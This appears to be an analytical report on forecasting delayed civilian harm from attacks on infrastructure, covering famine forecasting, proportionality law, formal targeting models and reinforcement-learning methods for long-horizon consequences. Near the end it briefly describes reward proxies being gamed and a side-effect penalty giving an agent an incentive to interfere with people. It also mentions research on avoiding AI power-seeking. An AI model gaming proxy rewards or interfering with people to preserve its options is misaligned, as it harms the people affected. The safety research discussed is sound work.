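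*An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (2024) compares the network's near-term projections with its next assessments in 24 African countries and Yemen. The projections gave the right phase 78% of the time, only slightly more often than repeating the previous phase, which was right 76% of the time. Most areas stay in the same phase from one report to the next, so overall accuracy is a weak measure of the forecasters' ability to foresee a change. The network also made the later assessments, so they may share some of the forecasts' errors.

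Hunger forecasts become less accurate as hunger gets worse. Backer and Billing (2021), in *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa*, found that projections for 25 countries were 84% accurate overall, but much less accurate for severe phases, and that they tended to predict more hunger than occurred. *Five levels of famine prevention* reports only 29% accuracy for famine itself. Some of those forecasts may have been wrong because they brought aid in time to prevent the famine. Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating how much aid a forecast assumes.

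### What machine learning adds to the forecasts

Several models predict hunger from data on conflict, weather and the economy. Foini, Tizzoni and colleagues (2023), in *On the forecastability of food insecurity*, combined such data with the World Food Programme's near-real-time monitoring of what people eat. Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger (2023), in *Predicting food crises using news streams*, added news reports. They searched 11.2 million articles for phrases linked to food crises and kept 167 phrases that helped predict a district's food insecurity phase.

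They then tested how many crisis outbreaks in 21 countries each method would have caught. They counted an outbreak when a district rose to Phase 3 or higher and stayed there for at least two reporting periods.

| Method | Share of outbreaks caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| FEWS NET experts | 51% | 71% |
| Model with prices, weather and conflict | 62% | 80% |
| Model with news | 77% | 80% |
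| Model with both | 91% | 80% |

Even the model without news beat the experts, which agrees with earlier World Bank research. The main forecasts were for 3 months ahead, and news still improved forecasts for 12 months ahead. But 91% is probably an overestimate for live use. The rule for declaring an outbreak also uses the forecast for the following quarter, which draws on data from the quarter in which the outbreak starts. If the researchers applied the rule as they wrote it, the real lead time for outbreaks was shorter than 3 months. The test data also end in 2020.

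News can reveal violence that other records miss. In Jamaame, a Somali district, news reports of conflict began to increase 5 months before hunger reached emergency level in July 2011. The standard count of conflict deaths showed none there until the summer of 2012. But news-based forecasts were less accurate where fewer journalists reported, so a siege that keeps reporters out would make the forecasts worse.

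The broadest test so far covers 80 countries from 2007 to 2024. In *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*, Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026) forecast crises 3, 6 and 9 months ahead, about equally well at all three. In areas where conditions changed over time, their best model scored 0.87 against IPC classifications, on a measure where 1 is perfect and both missed crises and false alarms lower the score. The outcomes that matter most after an attack are emergencies (Phase 4 or higher) and sudden deterioration, and the models did not perform satisfactorily on either because the data contained too few examples.

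### How much accuracy a sudden conflict costs

The independent evaluation of FEWS NET found that its forecasts were 60% accurate in South Sudan, compared with 78% overall, and attributed most of the difference to conflict. Accuracy was about 92% in Uganda and Cameroon, which are more stable. The 18-point gap is only a rough measure of the effect of sudden violence, because the South Sudan figure covers every forecast, including those for quiet months. Forecasters also got the rainfall in Somalia badly wrong in 2019, which partly explains why accuracy there was even lower, at 57%.

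A model trained on past data also has trouble with new kinds of shock. Dave English, a FEWS NET data engineer whom Button quotes, gives the example of the war in Ukraine, when major producers stopped exporting wheat and fertiliser. Experts can at least add such an event to their assumptions once it happens.

### The warnings about Gaza

In mid-2025 the IPC warned that a "worst-case scenario" was developing in Gaza. In August it confirmed a famine affecting 514,000 people, nearly a quarter of the population, as RTÉ reported. It expected the famine to spread unless there was a ceasefire and an end to restrictions on aid (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The ceasefire came on 10 October, and by 19 December no part of Gaza was in famine, according to the United Nations (2025).

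The spread that the IPC had forecast did not happen, but the ceasefire had changed the conditions that the forecast assumed. The outcome therefore does not show whether the forecast was right, because nobody observed what would have happened without a ceasefire.

Signs of the famine were visible for months before it was confirmed. The number of acutely malnourished children enrolled for treatment rose from about 2,700 in January 2025 to nearly 17,000 in August, then fell to about 2,900 by March 2026. Enrollment also depends on how many clinics are open, but a planner who followed it could have foreseen the famine without waiting for confirmation.

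The latest classification, published on 23 July 2026, puts all five governorates in Phase 3. Between mid-April and June, 1.2 million people faced crisis-level hunger or worse, and the IPC expected that number to reach 1.4 million by the end of the year. It warned that even small disruptions to aid could quickly undo the improvement.

### The warnings about Sudan

Sudan is a harder test because fighting and sieges kept moving. In November 2025, the IPC confirmed famine in El Fasher and Kadugli and named 20 areas at risk of famine until May 2026. A "risk of famine" means that famine could realistically happen if conditions turn out worse than expected, not that it probably will.

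| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2025: 20 areas at risk of famine | Surveys in December found malnutrition above the famine threshold in Um Baru and Kernoi, which were not among the 20 |
| May 2026: 14 areas at risk of famine | By October, malnutrition had passed the threshold in two camps in Eastern Jebel Marra, which was not among the 14 |
| May 2026: average or better rainfall and a good harvest | By October, severe drought covered more than half the country and crops had failed |

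In Um Baru, 53% of young children were acutely malnourished. The IPC did not classify a famine there, because malnutrition is only one of the three outcomes it assesses and insecurity limited the data on the others. The forecasters had identified the right regions, Darfur and Kordofan, but missed some of the worst places within them.

The latest full analysis is the IPC's *Major food and nutrition crisis persists as conflict enters fourth year* (2026), published on 14 May. It found no area in famine but 19.5 million people in crisis or worse, including 135,000 in catastrophe. In El Fasher and Kadugli, conditions had improved largely because starving residents had moved to places with more food. The analysts had enough data to project conditions after May for only 56 of 195 areas. A later IPC alert, *New evidence reveals rapidly worsening conditions across Greater Darfur and Kordofan* (2026),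 reports the failed harvest. allAfrica's *Drought and War Push Darfur and Kordofan Towards Famine* (2026) reports malnutrition rates of 38% and 30.8% in the two camps. In late November, the World Food Programme still considered famine a major risk.

### What a planner could use

Planners can learn from these reports how close an area is to famine, how much of its population lives on aid, and which events would make things worse. They should pay attention to the assumptions behind each forecast. In October 2025, FEWS NET (2025) expected an emergency in its most likely scenario for Sudan, but famine if conflict cut off trade and aid and isolated people from food. A commander whose attack would close a supply road in such a place could not rely on the milder forecast, because the attack would make that forecast's assumptions false.

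Planners would have to calculate the effect of a single attack themselves. In the invented city under siege, the attack would add 6 days' worth of flour to the shortfall over the 60 days if the substation took 10 days to repair, and 36 days' worth if it took 60. With probabilities of 60% and 40%, the expected addition is 18 days' worth. To estimate deaths from this missing flour, planners would also need to know what else people could eat, who would go without, and how many were already malnourished or ill.

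Research on past wars offers little help with that step. The closest study, by Machefer and colleagues, compared months in which an area had unusually many conflict events with its other months, adjusting for weather and other differences. Three months after a violent month, the probability of a food crisis was 1.7 percentage points higher according to one conflict database and 4.9 points higher according to another. Yet conflict events were among the weakest predictors in the model, while the best predictor, the local level of food prices, had no detectable causal effect. A ranking of predictors from such a model is therefore a poor guide to what an attack would do.

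Even the causal estimates cannot be applied to a single strike. They average over many kinds of violence, from a skirmish to the bombing of a market, and they measure effects on a district's phase rather than on deaths. The data don't measure sieges or aid restrictions, so some of the estimated effect may be due to those. An unmeasured factor that made both a violent month and a food crisis 1.2 to 1.4 times as likely might explain such effects away.

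The quantity a planner needs is the difference between two outcomes in the same place:

added hunger = hunger with the strike − hunger without it, given the siege and aid conditions at the time

Nobody can observe both outcomes, but researchers could estimate the gap between them with difference-in-differences, as they can for a lost water supply. That would take better data and several assumptions.

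| Data needed | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The date, place and type of each strike | Struck and unstruck places were otherwise on similar paths | Armies strike where they are also advancing or tightening a siege |
| Weekly records of road closures and aid deliveries | Researchers can compare strikes under the same access conditions | Every struck town is under siege, so none shows the effect of a strike alone |
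| A map of which mills, markets and ports supply whom | The strike did not affect the comparison area | A damaged port raises prices across the whole country |
| Frequent data on prices, diets, malnutrition and deaths | Missing data do not hide the worst cases | Surveyors cannot enter the hungriest towns |

Mills and bakeries would probably be the easiest place to start, because each supplies a limited area and bread prices react quickly. Ports would be much harder, since there may be no unaffected area to compare with. FEWS NET plans to use language models to extract chains of cause and effect from its old reports. These chains could show researchers what to measure and adjust for, but they will contain the analysts' beliefs about what causes hunger, so researchers would still have to test them against what happened after actual strikes.

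## Weighing late and uncertain harm against military advantage

Even with a forecast of hunger or disease, somebody has to decide how much harm a commander should weigh against the military advantage. That means choosing how far ahead to count, which figure to report, whether a later death counts for less, and how to treat harm that several attacks cause together. In the invented city, the first two choices alone can move the estimate from 5 deaths to 176 with the same facts about the substation.

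The figures below use the simplest version of the earlier estimate, in which each day without treated water causes 3 deaths. The blast kills another 2 people.

### Where to end the count

The table compares the planned attack with an option in which a temporary supply restarts the waterworks by the end of day 3, so the pumps stop for only one day.

| Assessment window | Deaths from lost water | Total with the blast | Total with supply restored by day 3 |
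|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 days | 48 | 50 | 5 |
| Until the repair is finished | 84 | 86 | 5 |

In these figures, each death counts toward the day without water that caused it, even if the patient dies a week later. Counting by date of death would leave even fewer deaths in the short windows.

With a 3-day window the two options look equally harmful, so the staff would see no reason to arrange a temporary supply, even though it saves 81 lives over the full window. A window that is too short can therefore distort the choice of precautions as well as the proportionality assessment.

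Forecasts get worse with time, especially for an epidemic, and this is the best argument for a short window. But a wider range would express that uncertainty better than a cutoff. Leaving out everything after day 30 amounts to forecasting zero deaths from then on, and in the city that forecast has a 40% chance of being wrong.

Rogers proposed another approach, which is to match the window for counting harm to the period of the military advantage. Gillard insists that the harm and the advantage come from the same attack, but does not treat the date of either as decisive. On Gillard's view, a staff can weigh a two-day advantage against two months of illness without contradiction.

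A more practical rule is to count until the extra deaths have nearly stopped. An assessor can check whether they have by doubling the window. Going from 30 to 60 days raises the city's total from 50 to 86, so 30 days was too short. Going from 60 to 120 adds no more days without water, although malnutrition or missed treatment might still add deaths. Some harm, such as that from unexploded munitions, has no clear end, so the staff have to choose a cutoff and should write down what they left out.

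### Most likely, average or worst plausible

The most likely outcome in the city is the 10-day repair, with 26 deaths, including those from the blast. The 60-day repair leads to 176 deaths, and the average is 86.

The most likely figure is easy to explain, and a "more likely than not" reading of the law would favour it. But it can underestimate total deaths when armed forces repeat the decision. If they made the same attack on ten separate cities and expected 26 deaths each time, they would expect 260 in all. About four of the ten cities would have the long outage, however, and the total would be around 860.

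The average gets that total right because it weights each outcome by its probability. It also fits Gillard's account of the law, in which a harm need not be probable to count and its likelihood affects only its weight. The advantage should be weighted the same way. If the blackout has a 70% chance of silencing a headquarters, the staff should compare the average harm with that chance of success, not with certain success.

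But an average doesn't show how bad the worst outcome could be. A 1% chance of an epidemic that kills 5,000 people adds 50 deaths to the average, the same as 50 certain deaths. A commander might reasonably regard the epidemic risk as worse, since a city that loses 5,000 people may also lose the nurses and engineers it needs to recover. The 1% estimate is also likely to be poor, because such events are rare.

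Using the worst plausible figure draws attention to such cases, but the figure depends on which further failures the staff consider. In the city it could be 176, or 698 if the hospitals fail too. If every assessment used the worst case anyone could think of, hardly any attack on shared infrastructure would pass, and commanders would probably stop reading the assessments.

The average is the best single figure for judging proportionality, provided that the commander also sees both outages and their probabilities. The long outage deserves more attention when choosing precautions, because a temporary supply saves the most lives in that case.

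That supply should lower the estimate only in proportion to the chance that it works. If it has a 50% chance of arriving and the city otherwise faces the original odds, the expected total is about 46 deaths instead of 5. Gillard gives little weight to repairs that attackers hope to make after capturing a facility, because military operations are too unpredictable. Gillard also considers relief from aid agencies too speculative, and finds it perverse to justify more harm by expecting others to relieve it. A generator already at the waterworks would be a much stronger reason to lower the estimate.

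### Whether a later death counts for less

Economists often discount future costs and benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 5% a year, a death in 20 years counts as 0.38 of a death today, and one in 50 years as 0.09. Over the 60 days that matter in the city, this discount would remove less than one of the 84 expected deaths from lost water from the count, while the 30-day window removes 36. The window is in effect a very harsh discount, because it gives full weight to a death on day 30 and none to a death on day 31.

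People who say that late harm matters less may mean that a death matters less because it comes later, that late deaths are less certain, or that somebody may still prevent them. The last two are factual claims, which the staff can include in the forecast. For example, the city lacks water on day 50 only if the repair takes 60 days, which has a probability of 0.4. If a day without water causes 3 deaths, the expected number of deaths from that day is 0.4 × 3, or 1.2. An assessor who then discounts those deaths further for uncertainty counts the uncertainty twice.

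The forecast should account for the chance of preventing harm, such as a 30% chance that aid workers deliver enough chlorine by day 20. It should also include the possibility that prevention gets harder, as it does when hospitals run out of supplies. Discounting later harm at a fixed rate per day can't represent both possibilities.

The remaining claim is that harm matters less simply because it comes later, and most moral philosophers who have written on it reject it. Henry Sidgwick argued in the nineteenth century that when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and economist, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" in 1928. Derek Parfit imagined someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. The harm to the child is just as bad as if it had happened the next day. The case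 closely resembles that of an unexploded bomblet that injures someone years after a strike.

The other side has several arguments:

- **People prefer benefits sooner.** That may justify a government in discounting its own citizens' benefits, since they share the preference. The civilians in the city have not agreed to discount their own deaths.
- **People may favour those close to them.** The economist Kenneth Arrow defended modest discounting partly on this ground. But a child who dies in week 6 is already alive on the day of the attack, and is no more distant from the commander than a child whom the blast kills. Parfit also thought that special ties could justify giving someone more help, but not inflicting grave harm on others.
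- **Without a discount, the future could demand unlimited sacrifice.** This is a serious problem for theories about how much each generation should save. It hardly arises for an attack whose effects last months and fall on a limited number of people.
- **Money spent later can save more lives.** Health economists use this argument to discount lives at the same rate as costs, because otherwise it could always seem better to postpone a programme. It concerns how to spend a budget that can earn interest, and a dead civilian gains nothing from the interest.

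A person who dies 40 days after a strike loses slightly less life than one who dies in the blast. For a child with 60 years ahead, the difference is about 0.2%, which is too small to justify discounting delayed deaths by enough to affect a decision.

The case against discounting is therefore strong for the weeks and months after an attack. It is less settled for harm to people born decades later, where the argument from closeness has more force. (The discount factor in machine learning uses similar arithmetic, but engineers often choose it for technical reasons.)

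### Harm from several attacks

When earlier attacks have damaged a city, an assessor can count only the deaths the next attack would add, or assess the whole campaign.

Counting only the deaths an attack would add suits the decision at hand, because a commander can still prevent those deaths but cannot undo earlier ones. But a commander who counts this way can approve every step towards a collapse. Suppose a commander fighting near another invented town judges that silencing an enemy headquarters would justify at most 50 civilian deaths. After each attack on the town's infrastructure, the headquarters finds another source of power, and the staff propose one more attack that they expect will silence it.

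| Attack | Added deaths | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 |
| 4 | 40 | 65 |
| 5 | 45 | 110 |

Every attack is approved, because each adds fewer than 50 deaths and is expected to bring the whole advantage. By the end, 110 people have died for an advantage the commander considered worth no more than 50 deaths, and the town has no working water supply. Although the arithmetic was correct, it was a mistake to approve the first attack without considering how likely others were to follow.

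In a campaign assessment, planners would ask that question at the start, as the rule on attacks that depend on one another requires. Gillard gives the example of Operation Fortitude, in which the Allies attacked around Calais in 1944 to draw German forces away from Normandy. The value of those attacks can be understood only together with the Normandy landing.

In the same example, the wider view counts the success of the Normandy landing as the advantage, which can outweigh a great deal of harm around Calais. Planners who assess a whole campaign could therefore use its success to excuse one needlessly deadly attack. They may also not know in January which targets they will attack in June. Gillard would not add up the harm from independent attacks, but repeated high harm may still be a reason to ask whether the attacker took the required precautions.

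The two methods work better together. The staff can assess the harm each attack adds and also keep a running total, with a higher commander required to review the campaign when the total reaches a set figure. In the example, a review at 25 deaths would have come before the two deadliest attacks.

Staff should also count lost spare capacity as a harm of the attack that destroys it. In the version of the invented city with two substations, suppose the second substation has a 20% chance of breaking down before the first is repaired, and that outage would kill 84 people on average. The first attack then adds about 17 expected deaths from lost water, even though it seems to cause none.

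After a war, a court or commission may want to divide the harm among its causes. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, does this by averaging what each cause adds over every possible order. In the earlier flour example, stopping the mills adds nothing to the shortfall if it comes before the siege and 36 days' worth if it comes after, so the mills' share of the 48-day total is 18 and the siege's is 30. These shares add up to the total, which is useful for reparations, but they are a poor guide for an attacker who already knows about the siege and should expect stopping the mills to add the full 36.

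### What the formal models compute

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) try to turn proportionality into a calculation in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*. They score each option for military advantage and civilian well-being, using probability-weighted averages. A fixed number, p, marks the point at which harm becomes excessive. Other tests reject an option if another offers a comparable advantage with less harm, and identify the best combination of advantage and civilian safety.

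The framework ignores outcomes whose probability falls below a chosen cut-off. A cut-off of 2% would exclude the epidemic with a 1% chance of killing 5,000 people, and so the 50 deaths it adds to the average. The framework also describes a single moment, although a system could run it again when the facts change. Zurek and colleagues do not test it on cases. They say the main difficulty is scoring harm and advantage, which the framework leaves to a human or to a model trained on human ratings. An earlier working paper, *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (2022), also compares weighted harm with weighted advantage.

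The Dutch researcher Clara Maathuis and various co-authors have built the largest group of models. *Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment for targeting* (Maathuis, Pieters and van den Berg, 2020) uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the damage is high" can be partly true. The model estimates the effects of a cyber operation, sorts them into advantage and harm, and applies rules to reach a verdict. Its verdict matched those of three out of four military experts on one invented case and all four on another. Guessing would match the majority in both cases a quarter of the time, and the experts also supplied the model's inputs, so this is very weak evidence for the model. The model has no variable for how long harm lasts.

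Later models use other techniques, but their tests are not much stronger:

- *Modelling the Influential Factors Embedded in the Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* links military, technical and social factors in a network of probabilities, which the researchers demonstrated on examples.
- Maathuis, in *Agent-Based Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, multiplies harms and gains by their probabilities and compares the totals. In 1,000 simulated scenarios, 630 came out as proportional. Without independent verdicts on the same scenarios, that number cannot show whether the model is right.
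- Maathuis and Scharringa, in *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, trained a model that combines fuzzy rules with a neural network. It reached an accuracy of 72%, or 64% when harm included psychological injury. Such a score measures agreement with the verdicts in the data, so it is only as good as those verdicts.

Two models from 2026 include time as a factor. Maathuis's *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* randomly draws levels of injury, death, damage and advantage at each of 100 steps, looks up the verdict in a table of 54 combinations, and counts the results. When all input levels were equally likely, 37% of verdicts were "disproportionate", rising to 44% when psychological harm was included. These percentages are the shares of combinations that the table labels disproportionate, 20 and 24 out of 54.

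In the basic model, no verdict affects later inputs, although the abstract mentions feedback loops. Deaths at one step do not make the next step more dangerous, and the model does not represent a pump that is still broken a month later. Maathuis leaves comparison with real attacks to future work.

The other 2026 model places verdicts on a grid, where each cell repeatedly adopts the majority verdict of its neighbours (Maathuis, in *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations with Cellular Automation*). An attack does not become proportionate because neighbouring attacks are, though the rule might represent how opinions spread among commanders. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of cells that end up proportional in the version with physical harm only, 2.2% in the text and 93.6% in a table.

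*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates a person and an AI system assessing one fictional strike together. The simulation includes real feedback, since trust, workload and the AI's authority affect one another over time. When trust collapses, the AI loses authority and the calculated military advantage falls with it, although the target has not changed. The model may help in studying teamwork, but it does not follow civilian harm from month to month.

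*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) comes closest to providing an assessment window. It labels harm from attacks on AI systems as short, medium or long term, and demonstrates the scheme on one invented case. These labels could remind staff to consider later harm, but estimating that harm would require a model that carries damage over from one day to the next, as dynamic infrastructure models do.

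### Lives and advantage have no common unit

Many lawyers object that no calculation can settle proportionality, because nobody can convert the value of disabling a headquarters into a number of lives. Gillard agrees that neither civilian harm nor military advantage can be weighed with mathematical precision. Taylor Woodcock, whose research is described in the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023), concludes that present systems cannot make the contextual and value-based judgements that the rule requires. In a 2025 policy note, the Dutch think tank HCSS warns that such tools may reduce the assessment to a calculation and displace human judgement.

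The objection is convincing against the fixed number p. Whoever sets p decides in advance how many deaths an advantage is worth, in cases they have never seen. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable commanders could disagree, for instance over an enemy meeting in a museum or in a hotel with civilians inside. They also point out that commanders can make such judgements without numbers.

The objection that lives and military advantage have no common unit is much weaker against forecasts, which estimate how many people will die and leave open whether that is excessive. Many useful comparisons are also between lives and lives, so they need no conversion. If a temporary supply reduces the expected deaths from 86 to 5 and the advantage stays the same, the commander should arrange it, regardless of the headquarters' military value. People can also recognise extreme cases without a common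 unit. For example, hundreds of expected deaths would be excessive for silencing a single sniper. Commanders can also check their decisions for consistency. A commander who refused an attack last month because of 50 expected deaths should be able to explain why 86 are acceptable now for a smaller advantage. Numbers can still influence commanders more than they should, but withholding the estimate would not make the deaths easier to weigh.

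The decision is harder when saving lives means giving up some of the military advantage. Suppose arranging the temporary supply would delay the attack by a week, and the enemy might move the headquarters in that time. The commander has a forecast that waiting would save about 81 lives if the supply works. The commander still has to judge whether that is worth the risk of losing the target, and the written assessment should give the reasons for that judgement as well as the figures.

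## Building an AI system that takes late consequences into account

A commander can weigh delayed harm only if the forecast includes it. Software that learns from past data will usually leave it out, because most records end before the harm appears. Engineers can correct this in several ways, but training a system to pursue results far in the future creates a safety problem.

### Why late harm drops out of training

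Most learning systems adjust their predictions to match labels, the outcomes recorded in the training data. Suppose a force trains a model on damage reports that analysts file within a week of each attack. Those reports would look the same whether repairs took 10 days or 60. The model could still get excellent test scores, because the test data would also end after a week.

Some deaths go unrecorded, for example because clinics without power stop reporting. If engineers enter a missing report as zero deaths, the model will learn that the most severe outages are harmless.

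Even a complete record leaves the problem of credit assignment, or working out which earlier decisions led to a late result. If 84 people die over two months in which a staff makes 40 decisions about fuel, repairs and attacks, the total doesn't show which decisions contributed to the deaths. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same difficulty for language models that take many steps before receiving one final score. Such scores become less informative as tasks get longer, according to a survey cited in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026). Another survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), counts 56 methods for dealing with this problem. Some look back from the result to the steps that made it more likely, and others use a language model to rate the steps along the way. These methods may help divide the 84 deaths among the 40 decisions, but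 only if the deaths were recorded.

An easily measured target can also replace the real one. If engineers reward a repair-planning system for megawatts restored, reconnecting a factory earns the same reward as reconnecting a waterworks that uses as much power.

### What the discount factor does

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Most versions add up the rewards with this formula, called the discounted return:

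G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, with harm as a negative reward, and γ is the discount factor. A value below 1 keeps the sum finite and often makes learning more stable. It also gives late harm less weight, which is hard to justify for deaths within months of an attack.

The table applies three daily discount factors to the 84 deaths expected from the loss of water in the invented city. As before, each death is assigned to the day without water that caused it.

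| Daily discount factor | Weight of a death on day 60 | Weighted deaths, full record | Weighted deaths, record ends on day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.046 | 30 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 0.55 | 65 | 14 |
| 1 | 1 | 84 | 15 |

Raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 1 adds 54 deaths to the count if the record is complete. It adds only 3 if the record ends on day 7, because every later reward is then zero regardless of the factor.

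An assessor who sees a discount factor should ask how long one step lasts. With a factor of 0.99 per day, a death on day 60 keeps more than half its weight, but with a factor of 0.99 per hour, it keeps only about one two-millionth.

### When early results point the wrong way

A short record matters more because early results can be a misleading guide to late ones. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) showed this for bank lending in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. They simulated loans using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, assuming that repayment raises a borrower's score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. A loan therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds.

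The researchers then required the bank to lend to black and white applicants at equal rates, a rule meant to help the disadvantaged group. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, the bank met the rule by lending to too many black applicants who were likely to default, and the group's average score fell. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously and the average did not fall. The simulation shows that the rule can hurt the group it was meant to help, but it covers only one round of loans and assumes the changes in score, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

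*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) replaced the assumed score changes with historical data, which works only where somebody recorded the late outcome. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) found that a fairer rule that costs the bank money on today's data can turn out better for the bank than a less fair one, with no loss of fairness, once each rule has changed the population it applies to. But if the bank measures its costs by prediction errors, its results can also improve because applicants become less creditworthy, since rejecting people who are less likely to repay counts as a smaller mistake. A performance measure that improves while civilians become worse off could mislead a military staff in the same way.

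Reversals seem to be rare in at least one industry, online platforms. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from platforms and universities. Most participants did not regard reversals as a common problem, and at Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 experiments. In one exception, Facebook removed some quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

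These results come mostly from small changes to apps, which users can respond to on the first day. In the invented city, the waterworks runs on backup fuel for 2 days, so the earliest measurements of the water supply would show no effect.

### Surrogate outcomes

Engineers who cannot wait for a late outcome can use a surrogate, such as tumour size in place of a patient's survival. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) use historical data to combine several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. They then use that prediction to estimate the late outcome of an experiment that has only early measurements.

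Athey and colleagues found that six quarters of employment data from a Californian job-training experiment could have replaced nine years of data, with standard errors 35% smaller. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested the method on a company's revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the estimated effects were indistinguishable from those based on the actual revenue. The early figures were useful for predicting later revenue, but choosing whichever policy raised early revenue most did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

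*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the method's three assumptions. The table applies them to a model that learns from peacetime outages and then uses diarrhoea cases from the first week after an attack to estimate deaths.

| Assumption | How it could fail in a war |
|---|---|
| Nothing else explains the difference between places with and without the attack | Armies attack cities where conditions are already getting worse |
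| The attack affects late deaths only through the early measurements | Failing hospitals also kill patients who never had diarrhoea |
| Early measurements predict late deaths equally well in both sets of data | Clinics run out of drips, so more of the sick die than in peacetime |

When the assumptions fail, the surrogate can improve while the real outcome gets worse. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) describes this as the least acceptable risk of using surrogates in medicine. In the city, this could happen if the outage closed clinics, because recorded cases would fall while illness spread. Chlorine levels in water samples would be a safer measurement, since they do not depend on patients reaching a clinic. Some people can also be harmed even when the average result is good. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*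 (2026) cites a method for calculating limits on how many people could be harmed in this way.

Many of the experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the assumptions hold on their own platforms. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods without random assignment were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong. The experts concluded that nothing replaces a well-run, long experiment. Nobody could ethically cut off a city's water to run one, so researchers would have to follow accidental peacetime outages for months, even though conditions differ in war.

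Surrogates are also available only after an attack. They can provide training labels sooner and help a staff revise its forecast in the first week, but the first forecast has to rely on other information.

### Causal models and simulators

Planners need a causal model to forecast the effects of an attack, because a model that only finds patterns can mislead them. Suppose aid agencies send water trucks to the worst-hit districts, so recorded deaths are higher where there were trucks. Software that ranked options by this pattern would recommend sending none. A causal model separates the effect of a truck from the agencies' reasons for sending it. Its builders have to state what causes what, and if they are wrong, more data may not correct the mistake.

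A simulator links the causal steps from the damaged substation to days without water, illness and deaths. Engineers can run it thousands of times with different repair times and use the results as training labels for the days that real records leave out. Liu and colleagues see a similar opportunity in lending, where a bank could aim directly at improving borrowers' scores, but they add that the benefit depends on how accurately the bank models outcomes. Similarly, if every run for the city assumed a 10-day repair, the results would include no deaths from lost water on day 40, however many runs there were.

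Simulation can also improve human feedback. People usually rate a chatbot's advice immediately after reading it, so they may reward advice that only sounds good. *RLHS* (2025) showed raters simulated consequences of the advice before they rated it, and the resulting systems gave more useful advice in three consulting tasks. The researchers caution that a simple simulation may miss causes that act through several stages, such as a power cut that leads to cholera.

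### Penalties for side effects

Another approach penalizes a system for changing its surroundings, so nobody has to list every possible harm. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) describes one version, which measures how much harder an action makes it to reach other states of the world. A state that takes N steps to reach scores γᴺ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If each step is a day and γ is 0.95, a working substation scores 1 without an attack, 0.60 if an attack causes damage that takes 10 days to repair, and 0.046 if the repair takes 60 days. The losses are therefore 0.40 and 0.95.

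The discount factor has the opposite effect here, because lowering it reduces the score for a distant recovery and so increases the penalty. With a factor of 1, neither repair would be penalized and only permanent damage would count. An engineer who set every discount factor to 1 to protect late victims would remove the penalty for slow repairs.

Turner and colleagues proposed a related method in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). It compares how well the system could pursue other goals after an action with how well it could pursue them after doing nothing:

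penalty = sum of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)| over the other goals

adjusted reward = reward − λ × penalty / scale

Q is the best discounted return the system could still achieve for a goal, and the scale can be the sum of the Q values after doing nothing. Suppose the goals are to supply water, run hospitals and mill flour, and each has a Q value of 10 if the system does nothing. An attack reduces these values to 4, 7 and 9. The penalty is the total reduction, 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, and dividing it by the scale of 30 gives 0.33. If the attack earns a reward of 0.5, the adjusted reward is 0.17 with λ at 1 and −0.17 with λ at 2. Whether the adjusted reward is positive therefore depends on λ, which gives harm a fixed weight relative to advantage, as p does in the proportionality model by Zurek and colleagues.

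*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists three limits of the original method. The method requires knowing the best possible return for every extra goal, has no principled way to set λ, and gives no guarantee about how often harm will occur. Overman and Bayati propose adjusting λ after each observed loss. For an attack on a water supply, each adjustment would come weeks late, after people had already died.

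The penalty also applies to improvements, so the system would lose points for restoring power to a hospital that had none. Losing points whenever options disappear may also give the system a reason to interfere with other people, for example by stopping residents from using up stored fuel. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) removes that incentive by rewarding the ability to carry out future tasks, but leaves actions with uncertain results to future work.

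*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that Turner's method worked even with randomly chosen extra goals, but the tests used gridworlds, which are simple simulations on a board of squares. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that penalties like Turner's are hard to use outside gridworlds because they require a full view of the surroundings.

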